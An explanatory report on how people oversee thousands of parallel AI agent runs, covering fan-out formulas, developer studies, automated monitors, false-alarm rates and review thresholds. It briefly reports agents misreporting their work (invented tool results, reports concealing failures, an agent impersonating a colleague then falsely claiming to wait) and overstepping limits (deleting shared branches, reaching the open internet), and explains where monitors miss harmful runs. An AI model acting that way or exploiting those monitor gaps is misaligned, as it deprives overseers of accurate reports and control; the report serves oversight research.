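# Human Oversight of Many AI Agent Runs in Parallel: Monitoring, Alert Triage, Staffing and Limits

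## Why parallel agent runs strain human oversight

Human oversight of AI agents means that people follow what the agents do, judge whether it is acceptable, and step in when it is not. This is fairly simple when one attentive person oversees one agent. But AI laboratories such as Anthropic now run thousands of agents on their own research and engineering, and their staff can read only a small part of what the agents produce. The laboratories, and anyone who relies on their assurances, now face the practical questions of how many agents people can oversee at once and what "oversee" means at that scale.

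### What an agent run is

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's central loop, in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the result, and repeats. The report uses "plans" to mean producing output that we would associate with planning if a person had produced it. An *agent run* is one agent working through this loop on one task from start to finish, with no person directing each step. An *agent-hour* is one agent running for one hour, so 100 agents running for three hours make 300 agent-hours.

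*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on the automation of its own research, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, isolated the obscure debugging option behind the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two to three days of work. Each hour of the agent's run therefore contained roughly eight to twelve hours of human work, which left a lot to review for anyone who wanted to check it properly.

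They would read the *transcript*, which records the material the agent received during a run, its written reasoning, its actions and their results. For the crashing jobs, that includes every setting Claude tried and what happened each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the contents in more detail (the tools the agent selects, the arguments it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components). The paper points out that all this is dense, long and scattered across components that can change or disappear.

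Reviewers cannot safely save time by reading only an agent's closing summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents sometimes invent tool results, write reports that conceal failures, or give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. Reviewers also cannot do the work beforehand, because they can inspect little besides the agent's goal and permissions before the run starts. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software, whose behaviour mostly follows from code written before it runs. An agent receives a goal and generates its course of action during the run.

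### Why laboratories start so many at once

Much machine-learning research consists of trying variants. In a parameter sweep, researchers repeat one experiment under many settings, and they can give each setting to its own agent. Anthropic says progress in large-scale research depends mostly on how fast a laboratory can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how quickly the results come back. On that view, running agents one after another wastes time.

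Unreliability is another reason to run agents in parallel. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. If attempts at a task succeeded independently with that probability, at least one of three would succeed about 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.24³). The real gain is smaller because attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, and somebody still has to pick out the attempt that worked. But extra attempts are cheap. In one Anthropic project, agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety (whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and shared their findings as they went. They used 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two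 human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring, but results like these still give a laboratory good reason to start more runs.

Evaluations also produce many transcripts, because a laboratory tests a model on a large collection of tasks, often several times each, and every attempt leaves a transcript. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about eight million hours, or some 4,000 working years.

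Agents also start other agents. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. The number of runs can therefore grow faster than the number of decisions people make. If an engineer starts ten agents and each delegates 30 tasks to sub-agents, 310 runs are under way, and the engineer may have thought about only ten of them.

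In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's new life sciences group prompted around 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for unknown protein families, as Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. The search lasted 21 hours, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which makes 19,950 agent-hours if all the agents ran throughout. The agents found an enzyme system with features reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, though its function is still unknown. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this, and told Hunt he thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than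 Anthropic suggested. The dispute matters for scientific credit but less for oversight, because even a scientist who steered the search closely could not have followed the agents individually. Spending one minute on each agent would have taken almost 16 of the 21 hours.

The DNA search was a special project, but everyday work at the company has moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into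 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The exact percentage deserves some caution because it depends on a model's judgement of its own family's contribution, but the upward trend is hard to doubt. No task that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, so people remained responsible for supervising all of them.

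杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic simultaneously in August. The company has somewhat more than 3,500 employees, so there were about eight agents per employee, and many of those employees have jobs that have nothing to do with checking agents.

### Three kinds of watching

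When a company states that people watch its agents, it may mean any of three activities, and they use very different amounts of attention.

*Following a run live* means reading the agent's steps as they happen, with the option of stopping it at any moment. This catches mistakes early, but it takes at least one hour of a person's time for every hour an agent runs. Even then, the person often falls behind, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Live following therefore allows only a low *fan-out*, the number of agents or robots one person can supervise at once without performance falling.

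A supervisor can cover more runs by *checking in at intervals*, either periodically or whenever an agent asks for a decision. At five minutes per run per hour, one person could cover twelve runs, but that leaves no time for breaks or for remembering what each run was about. The agent works unobserved between checks, and the supervisor relies on the agent's own account of what it has done. Mitchell and colleagues write that people who face a stream of approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

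Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, found that by August interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents, rose from 10% to 22%. An agent does no harm while it waits, but the waiting also tempts people to let agents continue without asking.

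*Reviewing only what a monitor flags* means that no person follows a run until something looks wrong. A *monitor* is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts or actions and scores how concerning they are. A *flag* is its mark on a run or action as possibly concerning. The work for people then depends on the number of flags rather than the number of runs, which is why a laboratory with 30,000 agents has little alternative for most of them. A flag on a harmless run, a *false alarm*, uses up a reviewer's time. A harmful run that the monitor doesn't flag, a *miss*, never reaches a person. (A harmful run that a reviewer looks at and passes is also called a miss.) Because the reviewer hasn't followed the flagged run, they also have to work out what the agent was trying to do before judging whether it did anything wrong.

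### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

However people monitor agent runs, their oversight is meaningful only if the person sees the relevant evidence, has time to read it, can tell good from bad, and can still change the outcome.

A supervisor may lack evidence because they get a summary instead of the transcript, or because no person or system read the relevant activity. *Coverage* is the share of agent activity that any monitor reads, and a reviewer who works from flags doesn't see the rest.

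Parallel runs put the most direct pressure on overseers' time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Rules on oversight mostly do not address this constraint. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret outputs, intervene and override. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether they realistically can do it at each decision point.

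People need practice to stay good at telling good work from bad. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the abilities they need when it fails. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from settings such as essay writing with chatbots, so it cannot establish how quickly the judgement of a laboratory's engineers would decline. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay had not written any code for about five months, but it is unknown whether that person had become a worse judge of code.

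The last condition is timing. *Offline monitoring* checks actions after the agent has carried them out, while *blocking monitoring* checks an action beforehand and can stop it. An offline check may be enough for a faulty code change that an engineer can reverse the next morning. It is much less useful when an agent has published private data or deleted the only copy of a file, because a reviewer can learn from the case but cannot undo it.

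### How oversight saturates

In a laboratory with many agents, the path from a run to a human decision has five steps. An agent carries out the run. A monitor reads the transcript or the individual actions and flags anything that looks concerning. *Triage* sorts the flags by urgency and discards the unimportant ones. A reviewer investigates each remaining *case*, which is a flagged run or a group of related flags. Finally, someone stops the agent, reverses its work or lets it continue. Capacity can run out at any step. There may be too little computing power to monitor every run, or so many flags that triage has to discard most of them. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and roughly 50 reach people. Reviewers may have a backlog, or keep it down by skimming. Even a correct verdict doesn't help if the engineer who could act on it is asleep. Adding capacity at one step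 can move the shortage to another, as when a more sensitive monitor gives the same reviewers more work.

Researchers who study multi-agent risk call this condition *oversight saturation*. Reid and colleagues list it among the failures of whole systems of agents, describing it as "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Saturation depends on how fast the agents act relative to how fast humans respond, so it can set in even when no single agent behaves unusually. A team that can close 40 cases a day but receives 50 falls ten further behind every day, even if all 50 are false alarms, and after a month a dangerous case may wait behind 300 others.

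Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents of several organisations meet. A laboratory's internal agents are the first, simpler kind. The laboratory has the authority to stop any of them but lacks the human attention to oversee them all. Saturation is partly a matter of choice, because the laboratory decides what happens to a run when no reviewer is free. If the run has to wait, every action that needs a check still gets one, but human review becomes a bottleneck and output slows. Anthropic describes this as the likely future of its own code review. If the run may continue without review, output doesn't slow, but actions go unchecked and people may not notice. A *throttle*, a rule that limits how many runs may start or continue according to review capacity, commits the laboratory to making runs wait, which leaves agents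 idle.

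## How many runs one person can supervise directly

The number of runs one person can supervise by checking in at intervals depends on how long an agent can safely work alone and how long each check takes. Robotics researchers worked out how to calculate this number in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to direct several search robots at once. The same calculation gives a first estimate for AI agents.

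### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot whose operator has stopped watching it. The robot makes progress for a while, then meets an obstacle or drifts off course and becomes less effective. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long its effectiveness takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to get the robot working properly again. IT is hard to measure directly because the operator spends most of it thinking.

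A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator is busy for IT of it. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's attention. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such fractions that fit into one person:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the operator is handling, while the others run by themselves. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea to study how operators can use the time that a robot's autonomy frees, including to run more robots. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while driving a single robot. Participants did many more sums when the control scheme left more of the driving to the robot.

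Suppose an AI agent can work for 40 minutes before it needs a check, and each check takes 8 minutes. Each agent then takes 8 of every 48 minutes, or a sixth of the supervisor's time, so one person can supervise at most 40/8 + 1 = 6 agents. After checking the first agent, the supervisor spends 40 minutes checking the other five and returns to the first when it next needs a check.

Supervising six agents would take up all of the person's time in this example. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time, and five would do so 83% of the time. The practical number is therefore closer to four than to six, even if nothing goes wrong.

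### Adding waiting time

Eight minutes per check is also optimistic if it excludes the time needed to remember what the agent was doing. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide interaction into four parts: surveying the robots and choosing one, recalling its goals and problems, working out what it should do, and giving the command. Only the last two matter much when a person operates a single robot. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, so interaction time depends partly on fan-out. If recalling the context adds 4 minutes to each check, the ceiling falls to 40/12 + 1, or about 4.3. Four agents would then keep the supervisor busy 92% of the time, and three 69%.

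The basic formula also assumes that the operator responds the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add a term for waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs attention. Suppose the AI agents in the example tend to need help in pairs. One agent in each pair gets help immediately and the other waits 12 minutes, so the average wait is 6 minutes. If the supervisor also takes an average of 10 minutes to notice that an agent needs help, the ceiling falls from six agents to fewer than three.

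| What the calculation includes | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes alone, 8 minutes per check | 40/8 + 1 | 6.0 |
| Plus 4 minutes to recall the context | 40/12 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Plus an average 6 minutes in the queue | 40/18 + 1 | 3.2 |
| Plus an average 10 minutes before anyone notices | 40/28 + 1 | 2.4 |

Cummings and Mitchell offer their version as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction. The limit matters most when an agent keeps working after the point where it needed help, because it can do damage before the supervisor responds. The lower figures are the relevant ones in that case. If the agent instead stops and asks a question, only time is lost, and a supervisor who cares mainly about output might sensibly start more agents than the formula allows and let some of them sit idle.

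### Experiments with drones and robots

Olsen and Wood tested how fan-out changes with the robot's abilities. Eight people competed for prize money to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and the researchers counted how many were active on average. The average was 1.46 when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.94 when they could bounce off an obstacle and continue, and 5.11 when they planned a route around whatever their sensors could detect. The planning robots averaged 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles, and 3.97 in the original mazes on a smaller display that forced people to scroll. Since fan-out for the same robot ranged from about four to nine depending on the maze and the screen, we shouldn't expect AI agents to have a single fixed fan-out either.

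The researchers had first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The results were much too high. Operators redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and they often set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with difficult ones. Benchmarks of how long a task an AI agent can complete unaided can overstate neglect time in the same way, so a model that can finish an eight-hour task does not necessarily have a neglect time of eight hours.

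Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting times in a simulated military mission. Each of their 12 participants supervised four drones, and the amount of automation varied. Some participants worked from a table of scheduled actions and others from a graphical timeline. A third group had a timeline on which the computer also pointed out busy periods and recommended changes. For a fourth group, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Participants took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a drone's problem, and a drone in the queue waited 35 seconds. When an operator had failed to notice a problem, the drone waited 264 seconds, more than three times as long as the repair took. (The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds.)

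Putting these delays into the formula cut the predicted ceiling by between 36% and 67%. The smallest cut was for the most automated version, where operators still overlooked problems. The third group struggled most. Its members became absorbed in the busy periods that the computer had predicted and lost sight of what the drones were doing, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that they were not effectively controlling the four they had. Helpful recommendations on a dashboard for AI agents can also distract the people using it. With only three people per group, the differences between groups are uncertain. Everyone had four drones, so the lower ceilings come from the formula and not from an observed drop in performance as the number of drones rose.

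*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the largest numbers of vehicles that operators had handled in earlier simulations. Operators who had to do much of the navigating or targeting themselves managed one or two. With some help in navigation and a computer that proposed actions for them to approve, operators generally managed four or five. They managed eight to twelve only when the automation took over navigation entirely or acted unless someone objected. The highest number, twelve, was for cruise missiles, which fly fast and do not return, so an operator can do little for them beyond setting a target.

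In this comparison, the number of vehicles per person rises when the person does less for each one, but that does not establish that the supervision was equally good. The researchers assigned the automation levels afterwards, and most of the studies had relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. In one study with up to four drones, operators did better when they approved each action than when they could only veto it. In another, they fell into the habit of accepting the computer's proposals and hit more things that were not targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also cite a model that penalized missed targets and delays, and predicted the best results with two to four drones and a significant decline beyond about five.

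Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a much larger number. In a 2021 field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one commander at a time used a virtual-reality display to direct a swarm of about 100 ground robots and drones through a mock town. The software continuously estimated the commander's workload and classified 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload. The study covered only two commanders, both trained members of the team that built the system.

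The commanders supervised groups of robots that shared a purpose, and the number of groups was far below 100. They typically chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software selected suitable robots and sent them. Drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with others. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

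Some agent runs can also be supervised as a group. A researcher can judge a parameter sweep by 100 agents as a whole and look at the outliers. Grouping does not help much when 100 agents are repairing 100 unrelated faults, because every repair needs its own explanation. Grouping also suits work in which losing a few robots is acceptable, but in a laboratory, one agent that deletes the wrong data can matter more than the 99 that behaved well.

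### Developers with several coding agents

People tend to supervise about as many coding agents at once as drone operators could handle when they approved each action. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who all had extensive experience running coding agents in parallel. Eight usually had three sessions open, and most worked with two to four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could send small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

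The interviewees described the same kinds of delays that Cummings and Mitchell had measured with drones. They missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. One who ran five or six agents at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it, so by the formula's logic had no capacity for a seventh.

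*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point in a given week. This figure measures how people use Codex and is only weak evidence of how many agents they could supervise, since most users may have no need for a third.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to make parallel supervision easier. It helped developers plan which tasks depended on which, logged what each agent had done, and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers worked on matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The tool seems to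 have reduced the time developers spent noticing which agents needed attention and remembering what each had done, but it does not seem to have made the agents' work easier to judge.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked more closely at how people judge agents' work. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Agents have improved a great deal since then. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They wrote instructions and restrictions beforehand, agreed a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces, and reviewed each result at the end. Corrections made partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another found that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would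 begin to do things nobody had asked for, which puts a rough limit on neglect time for the agents of that period.

Reviewing took long partly because the developers were unfamiliar with code they had not written. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. They also felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have altered other parts as well. This rereading greatly reduces fan-out. Suppose the agent with the eight-minute check needs two corrections of five minutes' work each, and the developer rereads everything both times. The agent then works for 50 minutes and the developer reads for 24, so the ceiling falls from 6 to 50/24 + 1, or about 3.1.

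None of this is a measured limit. Olsen and Wood describe how researchers could find one for robots by giving people one robot, then two, then three, and looking for the number at which the team stops getting more done. They avoided this method because each number needs many trials, and a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with coding agents. It would have to count missed errors as well as finished tasks, because a developer who stops reading carefully can finish more tasks.

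The best evidence so far that one person can directly supervise around three to five runs is that experienced users settle on that number, as drone operators did under similar conditions. If every Anthropic employee supervised four agents and did nothing else, the company could cover about 14,000 of the roughly 30,000 agents it had running in August.

### Errors that do not show on a display

The analogy with drones probably makes supervising research agents look easier than it is. A drone's position, course and current action fit on a screen. The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation sometimes let a drone fly into a danger zone or circle for no reason, but anyone who looked at the map could see the mistake. A research agent can make a serious mistake and still produce a result that looks right.

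Passi and Singh's report *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, describes two such mistakes from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents handle routine analysis. In one, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

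The second mistake was in labelling video frames by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible. The lead researcher checked the labels by plotting the left and right legs together, because they alternate when a fly walks. This plot makes some errors quick to spot, but only for someone who knows how flies walk, and even they may miss a shift of one frame.

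The remaining option, reading the transcript, makes interaction time very long. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question about presidents' birthplaces. The 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at the average adult speed of 238 words per minute. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those rates, 40 minutes of continuous output takes between four and six hours to read, and the formula gives a fan-out of just over one. Anyone who supervises more agents than that relies on samples, summaries or tests.

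Neglect time is also harder to interpret for a research agent. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can appear effective because it is approaching its target quickly, even though it is heading into a dead end and will have to back out. They also note that an operator can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing the robot down. A long neglect time is therefore desirable only if the agent is doing useful work during it, and the agent may instead have gone wrong early without anyone noticing.

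*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A dashboard would have shown an agent waiting for a colleague, which is not unusual.

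To find out how common such delays are, Wang and colleagues had a Claude model locate where each of 95 failed runs went wrong. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. If the steps were evenly spaced, a typical 40-minute run would go wrong after about 7 minutes and show it about 27 minutes later. A supervisor who measures neglect time up to the symptom would get 34 minutes and, with eight-minute checks, a fan-out of 5.3. Measured up to the error, neglect time is 7 minutes and the fan-out is 1.9. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often runs go wrong, and a model annotated it. In 37 of the 88 runs where human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake, the model traced the failure to an earlier step, which suggests that people may also notice errors late.

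Longer runs also leave more to check. If an agent can work for 80 minutes instead of 40, but its work takes 16 minutes to check instead of 8, fan-out stays at 80/16 + 1 = 6. Greater autonomy raises the number of agents per person only if checking time grows more slowly than running time. For some tasks, tests and clear summaries can keep checking time from growing as fast. For others, checking time may grow faster than running time, because the supervisor has had longer to forget the context and the agent has made more decisions that depend on earlier ones.

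In 72% of the failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent reader, human or AI, could have caught many of these mistakes in time. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, had handed much of their reviewing to other agents. One had models from several companies audit each other's work, and another ran separate passes for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity. The developers then concentrated on whatever was left. This shortens each check and lets one person cover more runs, but that person mostly sees the problems that the reviewing agents report.

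## How automated monitors choose which runs a person sees

Most of a laboratory's agent runs have no human supervisor, so a person sees a run only if an automated monitor flags it. Because harmful runs are very rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Laboratories therefore add more automated steps before a flagged run reaches a reviewer.

### From a score to a flag

A monitor usually follows written instructions about what counts as concerning to score actions or transcripts, and the laboratory flags everything above a chosen *threshold*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simple version for coding agents. Fixed rules score the obvious actions, a language model gives each of the others a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action that reaches the threshold goes to a person. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones.

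Some monitors only allow or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit its project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. The monitor checks whether the user has authorised most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The monitor should block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

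This monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. The monitor did worse on the company's test set when it could read both. But without them, it can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel a particular job looked up the job's name or made it up.

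### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful runs and falsely flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. A person who reviewed all 10,089 flagged runs would find about one harmful run in every 112.

The general formula is:

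share of flags that are real = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are harmful. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless runs that it flags. In the example, the formula gives 0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or about 0.9%.

In this case about 99% of the flags are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%. Assuming that 99% are real ignores p, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for computer security. Its example is a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector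 that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, and less by how well they recognise intrusions.

The same is true of the agent runs in the example:

| Change to the example | Real flags | All flags | Share real |
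|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| The monitor catches every harmful run | 100 | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| The monitor flags 0.5% of harmless runs | 90 | 5,090 | 1.8% |
| One run in 1,000 is harmful | 900 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| One run in 100,000 is harmful | 9 | 10,009 | 0.1% |

For half the flags to be real at the original base rate, the monitor could flag only about one harmless run in 11,000.

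The most serious incidents can be far rarer than one in 10,000. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and confirmed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. These incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

Laboratories have to estimate the formula's inputs. Reviewers can investigate flagged runs to learn what share are harmful, but this doesn't show how many harmful runs the monitor missed. In the example, ten harmful runs are among the almost 990,000 that the monitor did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have only a 1% chance of including one.

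### Adding a second stage

A laboratory can have a second monitor reread the flagged runs instead of sending all 10,089 to people. This monitor reads only about 1% of the activity, so the laboratory can use a more capable model or more reasoning on each run. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the real flags, reviewers receive about 500 false alarms and 72 real flags, so about one flag in eight is real. But the second monitor also discards 18 harmful runs. The first monitor missed ten, so 28 of the 100 harmful runs never reach a person. These percentages resemble those that Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives for the company's second stage, though its 80% figure comes from only five planted transcripts.

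Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent also has two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the false positive rate fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after both. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

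The first stage should flag too many runs rather than too few, because the second stage can dismiss false alarms but can't recover a run it never receives. In Anthropic's transcript search, the first scan looked for any sign of internet access, such as a public web address, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. An earlier search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed might involve internet access, and it missed one of the four incidents because the transcripts containing it weren't among them.

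A laboratory also has to test the second stage on runs the first stage flagged. The harmless runs in that group look suspicious, so a monitor that correctly clears 95% of ordinary runs may clear far fewer of them. If both stages use similar models, they may also miss the same kinds of harm.

### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary review. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to sending a harmless action to a person and 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked. If every review carries a penalty of 1, review is worthwhile whenever the chance that an action should be blocked exceeds 1/50, or 2%. Turan applied these penalties to 125 actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and found that sending almost everything to a person gave the lowest total penalty. To avoid every miss, the monitor had to flag essentially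 all the harmless actions too. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme penalty ratio would have favoured fewer reviews.

For a real laboratory, the gap between the cost of a review and the cost of a missed harmful run may be even larger. If a half-hour review costs $50 of staff time and a harmful run would cost $1 million, it pays to review any run with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful. The average run in the example has twice that chance before any monitor has read it. The laboratory should therefore review all million runs, which would take 500,000 hours.

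Reviewers have limited hours, so in practice the threshold for flagging a run depends on how many cases they can take. A rule such as "flag the riskiest 1%" doesn't limit that number, since it produces ten cases from 1,000 runs and 10,000 from a million. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a percentage does not define an operating policy without the expected number of cases for human review.

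People also have to agree on what they want flagged. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, each time as a different reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human engineers might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers. But when reviewers disagree this much, dozens of flags are false alarms to one reviewer and correct to another, so the monitor has no single false positive rate.

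### Why long runs raise more alarms

Many monitors score each step of a run separately, which gives a long run more chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. A harmless 200-step run then has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing without a flag, so the monitor flags about 18% of such runs. It would flag about 5% of harmless 50-step runs and 63% of harmless 1,000-step runs. To flag only 1% of harmless 200-step runs, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per step.

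These figures assume that false alarms on different steps are independent. In practice, whatever sets off the monitor once will often set it off again in the same run, so the flags are concentrated in fewer runs. A false positive rate still means little unless we know whether it is per step or per run, and the base-rate formula works only if p, TPR and FPR all use the same unit. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and avoided it by treating every ten log records as one event.

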